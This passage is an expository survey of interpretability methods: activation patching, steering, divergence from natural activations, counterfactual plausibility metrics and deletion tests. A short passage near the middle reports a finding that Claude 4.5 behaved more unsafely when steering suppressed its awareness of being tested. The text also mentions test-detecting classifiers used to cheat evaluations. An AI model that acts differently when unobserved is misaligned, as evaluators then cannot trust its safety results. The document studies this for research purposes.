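- **Steering** adds a fixed vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The vector is often the average activation on prompts that show the behaviour minus the average on prompts that don't.
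- **Sparse-autoencoder reconstruction** replaces an activation with an approximation built from a few learned feature directions, often after strengthening or weakening one of them.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, lists activations outside their usual distribution among the main risks of patching. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025), Grant, Han and colleagues studied how common such activations are and when they matter. They note that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

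### Mixing two natural activations

Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius $r$ in a plane. Take one activation at the right edge of the disc, at $(r, 0)$ from the centre, and one at the top, at $(0, r)$. Copying the first coordinate of the right-hand activation into the top one gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt{2}\,r \approx 1.41\,r .$$

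The patched activation is outside the disc, although each of its coordinates came from a natural activation. If natural activations fill the disc evenly, about one random patch in ten lands outside it. If they lie only on the disc's edge, which is a one-dimensional manifold, nearly every patch misses the edge.

Grant and colleagues proved that the only convex region that patching can never leave is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. ManifoldShap's guarantee of a zero score for unused features also requires a box. When coordinates are correlated, patching them can produce unrealistic combinations of activations, just as splicing rows of a table can when its columns are correlated.

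Grant and colleagues then tested three methods of changing activations in Llama language models. One added the difference between two average activations, and another replaced activations with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions. The third, Boundless DAS, is a version of distributed alignment search. This method learns new coordinates for the activation space so that each variable in a proposed algorithm has its own coordinates, then patches only those coordinates. They compared the changed activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the conclusions of studies that use these methods wrong.

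### When an unnatural activation matters

Some changes to an activation have no effect on later layers. If the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, and $Wv = 0$ for some vector $v$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$. Such vectors make up the *null-space* of $W$. For example, a layer that uses only the sum of two coordinates gives the same result if we add 5 to one and subtract 5 from the other. Grant and colleagues call such changes harmless for most purposes, however unnatural the activation looks. They extend the idea to any change that leaves the output of the rest of the network unchanged.

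They call a change pernicious if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations. In their example, four numbers feed three ReLU units, and the network answers "class A" if the units' outputs sum to more than zero. Each class has two natural activations. The difference between the class averages is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding it to class B's activations is meant to turn them into class A activations.

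| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B plus the difference, case 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B plus the difference, case 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The answer changes to A in both cases, so a researcher who checked only the answers would count both as successes. In case 2, the answer changes because unit 1 becomes active, as it does for a natural A. In case 1, it changes only because of unit 3, which is inactive for every natural activation.

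Grant and colleagues add that the answer no longer changes in case 1 after projecting the changed activation onto the line between the two natural As. They take this to confirm that leaving the data caused the effect. But both changed activations project to the same point, the average of the two natural As, for which the network computes a sum of 0. The projection therefore also removes the effect in case 2, where the network used a normal unit. An average of natural activations can be unnatural, which is a problem for any method that uses averages as its standard of realism.

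A change can also be dormant, meaning that it has no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a class C, which a signal from elsewhere in the network can trigger. The signal has to exceed 1.25 for a natural activation of class B, but only 0.75 after the change in case 1. A tester who tried only signals below 0.75 would not notice the difference, and nobody can try every context.

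Another example from Grant and colleagues works like the two-column model $x_1 + K(x_1 - x_2)$. The output is $h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_3 + h_4)$, and $h_1 = h_2$ in every natural activation, so the first two terms cancel. The activation $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ gives an output of 1, and $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ gives −1. Copying only $h_2$ from the second into the first produces $(1, 3, 1, 1)$, which also gives −1. The patch seems to show that $h_2$ carries the answer, although $h_3$ and $h_4$ determine it in every natural run. They think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real networks.

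They emphasise that whether a change does harm depends on the claim it is meant to support. A change in the null-space is harmless to a claim about a layer's output but can undermine one about the contribution of a single weight. A researcher can only show that a direction has no effect by moving activations along it. Defenders of unrealistic test inputs could add that case 1 reveals a fact about the network, which is that unit 3 responds to that vector. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the network uses unit 3 to recognise natural As.

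This makes it hard to automate the distinction between harmless and pernicious changes. Nadaf (2026) built a version of the distinction into *reward-lens*, software for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The software measures how far a patched activation is from the average natural one, relative to how much natural activations vary in that direction. It labels distant patches harmless if they have little effect and pernicious if they have a large one. These labels can be wrong, because a dormant change has little effect until the context changes, and a patch can have a large effect through normal units, as in case 2.

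### Training patches to stay near natural activations

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by adding a term to the training of distributed alignment search. For each patch, they collect natural activations that already have the values the patch is meant to produce, and average them to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$. The added term, the counterfactual latent loss, pulls the patched activation $\hat h$ towards this target in both distance and direction:

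$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\|^2 \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat h \cdot h_{\text{CL}}}{\|\hat h\|\,\|h_{\text{CL}}\|} .$$

In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small weight on this term brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. Grant and colleagues also tested a version that applies only to the coordinates carrying the variables, on a small network trained on artificial activations with ten classes. The earth mover's distance along those coordinates fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and patches gave the intended answer over 99% of the time with either training method.

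The benefit was clearer when they learned the coordinates on one group of classes and tested them on another. Across 30 training runs, lower divergence went with higher accuracy on the new classes, and differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. The runs used three different combinations of training terms, so the choice of training method may explain part of this relationship. Grant and colleagues say that staying closer to natural activations lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out. The target is also an average, which can fall outside the group being averaged, as the average of the As does in their own ReLU example.

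### Straight and curved paths

Steering usually moves an activation in a straight line. If natural activations lie along a curve, that line passes through regions where no natural activations occur. Researchers have found clear curves for concepts with a natural order, although token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis at some tokens and estimates of dimension across layers are biased.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's prediction for the next one closely matched that distribution. Activations for distributions with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100 lay along a curve. The researchers then steered activations from the mean-300 end towards the mean-700 end. When they steered in a straight line, the predicted distribution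 was much wider than it should have been by the time its mean reached 500. Steering along a curve fitted to the activations moved the mean while keeping the standard deviation close to 100.

A calculation shows why a straight line might do this. An equal mixture of two normal distributions with means of 300 and 700, each with a standard deviation of 100, has a mean of 500 but a standard deviation of 224. Moving halfway between two activations may not produce exactly this mixture, but it can have a similar effect.

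Wide predictions can occur naturally. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of the list from 300 to 700 partway through, the unsteered model's predictions widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The problem with straight-line steering was that it changed the width when the aim was to change only the mean.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, made a similar comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For days of the week, the curve is a loop. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be 22% of the radius from the centre and about 80% from the nearest days, Tuesday and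 Wednesday. Accordingly, when the activations were steered along the straight line, the probability jumped from the starting day to the final one, and unrelated words sometimes became likely in between. When they were steered along the curve, the probability passed through Tuesday and Wednesday in order.

They also fitted a curve $\mathcal{M}_y$ through the model's natural output probabilities, and scored each path by how far its outputs strayed from that curve. If $\gamma(t)$ is the output at point $t$ on the path, the score is

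$$E = \int_0^1 \min_{q \in \mathcal{M}_y} \Bigl[-\ln \sum_i \sqrt{\gamma_i(t)\,q_i}\Bigr]\,dt .$$

The quantity in brackets is zero when the output and the natural distribution $q$ are identical, and grows as they overlap less.

The two curves come from the same questions, so activations at the averages should give nearly natural outputs almost by construction. In the more informative test, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a series of outputs along the natural output curve and searched for activations that would produce them. They measured how closely the path of these activations followed the curve of natural activations, using $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match.

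| Task | $E$, straight | $E$, curved | $R^2$, straight line | $R^2$, path found from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The activations that produced natural outputs were therefore closer to natural activations than a straight line was, though only moderately close for ages. This doesn't show that natural outputs require natural activations. The search could change activations only along the 32 main directions in which natural activations vary, so it could not find solutions elsewhere. Even within those 32 directions, many changes must leave the output the same. For the weekdays, the output is a probability for each of the seven days and one for "other". These add up to 1, so only seven can vary freely, and for any one prompt at least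 25 of the 32 directions have no effect on the output for small enough steps. The score also ignores any part of the path in directions where the natural curve hardly extends.

Wurgaft and colleagues found the same advantage for curved paths in a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Straight-line steering between two positions produced a blurred car that then jumped to its destination, while steering along the curved path moved it smoothly up the hill. All the concepts they tested have a known order or layout, and their language-model tests cover only the next token. It is still unclear whether the method would work for refusal or flattery, where nobody knows in advance what the curve should look like.

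### A generative model of activations

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) avoid having to specify a curve. They trained diffusion models on a billion activations from the middle layer of Llama models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The trained models generate activations, much as image generators produce realistic images.

To correct a steered activation $z_0$, they first mix it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

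$$z_t = (1 - t)\,z_0 + t\,\varepsilon, \qquad t = 0.5 .$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 steps. It has learned to turn noisy activations into natural ones, so the result should be a natural activation that resembles the steered one. Adding more noise allows a stronger correction but preserves less of the steering.

The correction made steered text more fluent for the same strength of effect, as judged by another language model. This held for steering towards positive sentiment, features from a sparse autoencoder, and personality traits such as "evil". In one example, steering towards scientific testing made the model repeat a phrase about "the determination of the method", but with the correction it wrote a sentence about official testing methods. The improvement for positive sentiment increased with the compute used to train the diffusion model.

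Luo and colleagues also compared activations from their model with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions. The table shows each set's Fréchet distance from real activations, which measures how much two sets differ in their averages and spread.

| Activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real ones | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Generated from pure noise | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Sparse-autoencoder reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

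The sparse-autoencoder reconstructions did worse, although each started from a real activation. Luo and colleagues then replaced real activations in the larger model, either with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions or with versions made by adding noise to the activations and removing it with a diffusion model. The reconstructions raised the larger model's prediction error by 0.20, while the diffusion versions raised it by only 0.05. Luo and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder strays further from natural activations because it is limited to a few features for each one.

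The objection to generated counterfactuals applies here too, because a diffusion model used to correct steered activations may add features that usually accompany the steered concept, or remove part of the steering. The corrected activation is then evidence about what the language model does in a natural state, but no longer about the effect of the original steering vector. The diffusion model also corrects each token's activation separately, so it can produce a sequence of activations that are each natural but never occur together.

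### How long steering vectors are

Strictly speaking, almost every steered activation is unnatural. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that, under assumptions they consider realistic, the probability that any prompt produces exactly the steered activation is zero. There are only finitely many prompts of limited length, so their activations are isolated points, and steering would have to land exactly on one of them. The theorem also applies to changes too small to affect any output, so it doesn't measure how unusual a steered activation is. *Why Steering Works* (2026) instead assumes that a model's abilities decline steadily as steering moves activations further from natural ones.

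In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared the length of steering vectors with the length of naturally occurring changes in activations. Their prompts contained ten worked examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. A shuffled version paired the same words wrongly, so it no longer demonstrated the task. The natural change is the difference between a model's activations on the two versions. Shih and colleagues then tried to restore the right answer on shuffled prompts with a function vector, a steering vector built from the average outputs of selected parts of the model on correct prompts.

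In a Qwen model, the vector that worked for turning present-tense verbs into the past had a length of 211, about 77 times the median natural change of 2.74. In a Llama model, the vector that worked for translation had a length of 20.2, about 26 times the median natural change of 0.78.

The table shows how much each intervention raised the probability of the right answer relative to an alternative, on a logarithmic scale. A value of 1 equals the gain from copying in the last token's natural activations at the chosen layer and every later layer. This copying always reproduces the model's answer to the correct prompt, because the model computes its answer from the last token's final activation.

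| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation from the correct prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Steering vector, shortened to the natural length | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Steering vector, full length | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Other meaningful directions, same full length | 0.61 to 0.67 | −0.32 to 0.09 |
| Random direction, same full length | 0.18 | within the range above |

If steering worked by recreating the activation the model normally has during the task, copying in that activation should have worked at least as well, but it did almost nothing. The steering vector also did almost nothing at a natural length. Size alone doesn't explain the effect, since a random direction of equal length did much less in both models. In Llama, only the vector for the right task worked. In Qwen, a vector made for another task and two directions based on the natural change worked slightly better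 than the function vector, so its success there is weak evidence that it represents the past tense.

Shih and colleagues chose these two settings because steering was strong in them, and they changed only the last token's activation at one layer. The model may normally keep the task in several tokens or add it to the last token over several layers. If so, no single natural activation would be enough. Their results show that effective steering can be very different from the natural change at the same place, but not how often this happens.

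### Why a fluent answer is weak evidence

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, propose that later layers pull unusual activations back towards regions that produce coherent text. This could explain why a model still writes sensible text after a change 26 or 77 times as large as the natural one. The researchers compared natural activations from Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with artificial ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same averages and correlations. Natural activations usually grew slightly in length as they passed through a group of layers, while the artificial ones shrank at many layers. At the best layer for each model, natural activations grew more than artificial ones in 97% to over 99% of comparisons.

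As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth gradually approached that of natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction. Similar growth doesn't prove that the activations had become natural, and even a fully corrected activation may end up in a different natural region from the one the tester intended. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations for refusing and complying with a request lay in separate regions, and moving a single token's activation into the refusal region made the model refuse a harmless request.

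These artificial activations would also pass the distance check in Nadaf's software, because they have the same averages and correlations as natural ones. A tester who relied on that check would miss a difference that strongly affects the next few layers.

If models produce coherent text after almost any change to their activations, coherent text is weak evidence that the change was realistic. It is also weak evidence that the model reached its answer in the usual way. In the ReLU example, the network reached the right answer through a normal unit in one case and through a hidden unit in the other.

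Shih and colleagues devised a stricter test. They trained a model to follow a series of moves and write down its state after each one, including a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They then edited the activation at that bit to represent the opposite value, but left the text unchanged. If the model computes from this value, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so in 80% of cases for one set of rules and 91% for another, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random directions. When they changed the next move, the model's answer changed accordingly. An edit that merely pushed the model towards a particular answer could not have produced this pattern.

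A function vector for the same task gave the intended next state in 64% of cases under the first set of rules, so it was less reliable than the edit. It was also over twice as long as the edit, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that carry the bit. These measurements show that the vector doesn't directly make the same internal change as the edit, which couldn't be learned from the answers alone. Later layers might still convert it into that change.

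Few tasks have rules this clear, so researchers usually have to combine several weaker tests. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, strong evidence for a mechanism requires that patching it in restores the behaviour, removing it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves the behaviour, and the results hold for new examples. Grant and colleagues suggest repeating each intervention in different contexts and checking which ReLU units become active, a check that would have exposed unit 3.

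A good output may be enough for someone who only wants to control a model, but not for someone who uses steering to find out how it would normally behave. Mishra and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests. When researchers used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being in a test, unsafe behaviour increased, reaching 8% in one trial. The model may behave worse when it doesn't recognise a test, or the steering may have disrupted its safe behaviour directly. Steering with equally long vectors for unrelated concepts can help separate these explanations, because disruption alone should affect behaviour whatever the concept.

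Mishra and colleagues also warn that successful steering doesn't prove a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt. Their theorem rules out only prompts that produce the same activations. Different activations can lead to the same words, so if steering produces a harmful answer, a prompt may or may not be able to produce it too. Anyone who has the model's weights can steer it directly, without such a prompt.

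## How realism is measured, and whether the measures agree

Many comparisons in earlier sections depend on a score for how realistic an altered input is, and researchers calculate that score in several ways. A catalogue from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) divides these scores into those that measure distance to real examples and those that directly estimate whether an input is an outlier.

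The simplest measure of realism is the distance to the nearest real example. It needs no trained model, but unrealistic inputs can easily score well. For example, an adversarial example made from a training photograph scores almost perfectly because it is extremely close to that photograph.

The *local outlier factor* takes into account how tightly packed the data are. Let $r(x, o)$ be the distance from an input $x$ to a real example $o$, or the distance from $o$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour if that is larger. The local density $\rho(x)$ is 1 divided by the average of $r(x, o)$ over the $k$ real examples nearest to $x$, a set written $N_k(x)$. The score is

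$$\mathrm{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{\rho(o)}{\rho(x)} .$$

A value near 1 means that the input is about as isolated as its neighbours are. A much larger value marks an outlier.

Another option is to fit a density model, such as the kernel density estimate that ManifoldShap can use, and report the density at the input. A third is to train a classifier to tell altered inputs from real ones. If it does no better than guessing, the altered inputs look realistic, at least to that classifier, but a weak classifier will make any method's inputs look realistic. Model owners have used the same kind of classifier to recognise a test and cheat on it.

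### Two scores that disagree

Suppose a company has eleven clerks, who earn from £20,000 to £21,000 in steps of £100, and five directors, who earn from £80,000 to £88,000 in steps of £2,000. Is £21,500 or £83,000 the more realistic salary?

| Score | £21,500 | £83,000 | More realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest real salary | £500 | £1,000 | £21,500 |
| Local outlier factor, $k = 1$ | 5 | 1 | £83,000 |
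| Kernel density, relative to £83,000 | 8.5 | 1 | £21,500 |

The kernel density estimate here uses bumps with a standard deviation of £500. Each ranking makes sense. The lower salary is closer to one that somebody earns, but its distance from a group with a narrow pay scale is five times the usual gap. The higher salary fits comfortably within the directors' pay range, but the company has few directors.

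Density can also be a misleading measure of realism in high dimensions. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, density is highest at the centre, yet nearly every draw lies about 55 units away. A density score would therefore rank the centre above all the real draws. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures. *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) warns counterfactual researchers about relying on generative models to detect unusual inputs.

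None of these scores depends on where the person started, so they can't detect forbidden changes such as the altered ages in Pegios and colleagues' counterfactuals. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024), which found no agreed metric for plausibility, proposes using data that follow the same people over time, since such data can show which changes people actually make.

### How far the scores agree on images

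Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Does Target Class Matter?*, compared several plausibility scores on counterfactuals for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. They ran five search methods on nine networks, with 100 images for each target class. The alibi-CF method roughly follows Wachter and colleagues. Min-Edit, C-Min-Edit and PIECE search the latent space of a GAN, and alibi-Proto-CF uses an autoencoder to pull the image towards a typical member of the target class.

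One of the scores, IM1, uses a separate autoencoder for each class. It divides the target-class autoencoder's error in rebuilding the counterfactual by the original-class autoencoder's error, so lower is better. Another score is the average structural similarity between the counterfactual and real images of the target class. Kareem and colleagues added Moran's I, a statistic from geography that measures whether neighbouring pixels have similar brightness. It is near 1 for smooth images, near 0 for random noise and −1 for a checkerboard.

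The table shows the averages for handwritten digits. The plausibility scores cover only counterfactuals that reached their target class.

| Method | Success, all targets | Success, at least one target | IM1 (lower is better) | Similarity (higher is better) | Moran's I (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alibi-CF | 61% | 77% | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Min-Edit | 62% | 98% | 3.46 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
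| C-Min-Edit | 69% | 99% | 3.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| PIECE | 27% | 79% | 3.03 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| alibi-Proto-CF | 67% | 100% | 1.08 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

Alibi-Proto-CF gave the most plausible digits according to IM1 but the least plausible according to Moran's I and similarity. Low IM1 and high similarity are both good, so the two scores would have a strong negative correlation if they agreed. Their correlation was 0.014 across 22,877 individual counterfactuals, and −0.066 on CIFAR-10. Moran's I and similarity agreed slightly better, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.17, but Kareem and colleagues attribute this mainly to alibi-Proto-CF doing badly on both.

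The way IM1 is built may explain part of the conflict. If neither autoencoder can rebuild an image, both errors are large and their ratio is about 1. An image with errors of 10 and 10 therefore gets a better score than one with errors of 2 and 1, although the second is closer to real digits of both classes. One of the alibi-Proto-CF images that Kareem and colleagues show has a checkerboard in its corner, a flaw that IM1 could miss. Moran's I detects checkerboards, but it would give a good score to a smooth blob that looks like no digit. Kareem and colleagues suggest using it only to filter out certain bad images.

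The choice of target class also affected the results. Most methods reached at least one target for nearly every image, but a much smaller share of all targets. PIECE turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts, but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. A study that tested only the easiest target would make PIECE look much more reliable than it is. PIECE had the best or joint-best similarity and Moran's I on the digits, but these averages leave out its many failures, so they may mostly describe easy cases. Some of the failures came from time limits, and possibly from bugs in the original code, so not all of them show a weakness of the method.

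### What people make of realistic counterfactuals

Kareem and colleagues conclude that human judgement may be needed to assess plausibility. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared the standard scores with people's ratings of counterfactuals on three datasets. The correlations were generally weak and depended strongly on the dataset, so a score that matches people's ratings on one dataset may not match them on another.

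Human ratings also have problems. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes a survey in which 206 people, recruited through the website Prolific, each rated 30 counterfactual scenarios. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) lists the eight things they rated: overall satisfaction, feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust, fairness, complexity and understandability. The ratings were correlated with one another, probably because people judged each explanation as a whole. A high rating for feasibility, the item closest to realism, may therefore partly mean that someone liked the explanation. The scenarios came from real counterfactual methods, but the researchers altered some of them to get a wider range of quality. The survey is therefore better suited to studying how people rate explanations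 than to estimating how good the methods' usual output is.

Another approach is to measure what people learn. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) introduced a game in which players look after aliens called shubs and must work out what to feed them, with counterfactual explanations as feedback. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), players who received the closest counterfactuals learned better than players who received plausible ones. The two groups did not differ in how helpful or usable they found the explanations, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect.

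Close counterfactuals may help because they show where the model's decision changes. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a loan applicant who earns £30,000 learns the exact threshold from a counterfactual of £45,000. A more typical salary of £52,000 would show only that the threshold lies between £30,000 and £52,000. Plausibility also has little chance to help in the game, because nobody knows what a normal diet for a shub looks like. People who already know a subject might learn more from realistic examples.

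### Deleting the most important features

Researchers usually test feature attributions by deletion, because nobody knows which pixels actually matter to a network. They replace the highest-ranked pixels with some filling, a few at a time, and record how fast the model's output falls. They take a steep fall as a sign of a good explanation. Insertion starts from an image made only of filling and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Both tests produce the same kind of partly blanked images that ResNet-50 classified as crossword puzzles.

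The choice of filling can determine which explanation scores best, even for a linear model. Suppose the weights are 1 and 3 and the input is $(10, 1)$. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by 10 for the first feature and by 3 for the second. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes it by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so the second feature now matters more. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that for linear models, zero filling favours methods such as Input × Gradient and uniform noise favours the plain gradient. On ResNet-50, the deletion ranking of more than 15 attribution methods changed considerably with the filling.

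The insertion ranking was more stable, but for a bad reason. About 80% of an insertion score came from the stage when the images were still highly unrealistic, measured by their distance to the nearest real image in the network's activations. Insertion therefore mostly rewards explanations that get the network out of that stage quickly.

Picard and colleagues also found that fillings that removed more information made the images less realistic, and that filling the gap with a generative model did not avoid this trade-off. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) presents generative filling more favorably, using the image generator Stable Diffusion to fill the gaps. But a good generator may paint the head back onto a bird whose head was removed, which makes the image realistic but leaves nothing deleted.

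### Retraining the model

Sara Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much of the fall in a deletion test can come from unfamiliar inputs. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still held most of the information needed to classify them, but the first network had not been trained to use it in that form.

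Their test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", builds this step in:

1. Compute the attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and repeat this five times.
4. Measure the average accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the attribution.

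By this test, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) were no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of an attribution, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better.

One objection is that the retrained network is not the one that the attribution explained. Hooker and colleagues accept this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence that the pixels were uninformative. As in Hooker and Mentch's retraining test, another feature can stand in for the deleted one, so a correct attribution may seem worthless. Hooker and colleagues recommend deleting different shares of the features to detect such redundancy. This would show that the features are interchangeable, but not which one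 the original model used. *GANMEX* (2020) accordingly describes ROAR as more of a test of whether an explanation finds the key features of the dataset.

ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the deleted region. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each picture in a set of bird photographs without using a model to choose the pixels. When they deleted scattered pixels, a retrained network was still 71% accurate, because a network can guess missing pixels from their neighbours. When they deleted one solid rectangle, which makes this much harder, accuracy fell to 28%. Marking compact regions can thus improve an attribution's score. Song and colleagues confirmed this by blurring attribution maps, which can't add any information about the model. The blurred map got a better ROAR score than the original in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a better score in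 78 of 81 under ROAD, a later variant meant to correct some of ROAR's faults.

### Training on masked inputs from the start

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject part of the reasoning behind ROAR. They argue that, for any one trained model, replacing the features is clearly what caused its confidence to drop. They worry instead that the size of the drop depends on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights. Suppose a language model learns to classify the sentiment of single words, and a tester replaces the word with a special mask token that never appeared in the training data. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for that token. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned, so Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned".

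They remedy this by including masked inputs in training. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six datasets, but made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked texts.

Training models on masked texts also changed which explanations scored best. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, one test measures how much confidence a model loses when it sees only the words an explanation selects, so lower is better. With ordinary models, the Anchors method scored 11.9 and LIME scored 20.0. With models trained on masked texts, the ranking reversed, with Anchors at 31.0 and LIME at 27.1. The first ranking therefore depended on how ordinary models react to masked text.

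Unlike ROAR, this approach tests the model that people will use, but only if the developer trained it this way, so it can't help with a model already in service. Hase and colleagues also can't guarantee that the approach removes all influence of the random starting weights.

Hase and colleagues treat a loss of accuracy as a sign of an unfamiliar input. In a side result, ordinary classifiers often lost over 10 points more accuracy when they replaced missing words with likely ones from a language model than when they used the best simple mask. By this measure, the realistic replacements often seem less familiar than the mask. But a realistic replacement can also change what a sentence means, and then the classifier should change its answer.

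Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, offer a compromise for existing models. They train a copy of the model a little further on randomly masked inputs, use that copy to judge every explanation, and never delete a larger share of an input than was masked in training. They tested this by replacing more and more of a reasonable attribution with noise, so that they knew the correct order of quality. The table shows how well each test recovered that order on CIFAR-100 when it deleted the highest-ranked pixels. A score of −1 is perfect, and +1 means a fully reversed order.

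| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 |

For GradCAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, the two older tests rated the noisier maps higher. When Zheng and colleagues deleted the lowest-ranked pixels instead, all the tests ranked the maps correctly for both methods, so on this dataset reversing the order of deletion would have solved the problem without further training. But on one set of machine sensor readings, plain deletion of the lowest-ranked parts reached a correlation of only 0.22 with the correct ranking, compared with 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

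### Neighbouring records for language models

Language models can explain their answers, and testers check these explanations by changing the question. Some earlier tests inserted random words, but Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such edits are often irrelevant or produce text unlike any real question. Changing one concept at a time can make a patient's record medically inconsistent, and it can't show whether an explanation captures how several factors combine. If the new question is too different from the original, predicting the model's answer depends on what the model knows about the world as well as on the reasons it gave.

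Mayne and colleagues avoid having to measure realism by using records that already exist. They took seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and turned each record into a short written question. For each question, they found others in the same dataset that differed in at most two features, which gave 7,000 pairs. A second language model saw the first one's answer to one question and had to predict its answer to the other, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

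$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}} .$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the score is a third.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and all of them gave explanations that helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. The researchers take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

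Like other tests confined to the data, this one can't separate the effects of features that always change together. The scores therefore show how useful the explanations are for predicting the model's answers to ordinary questions, but are weaker evidence of how it reached them.

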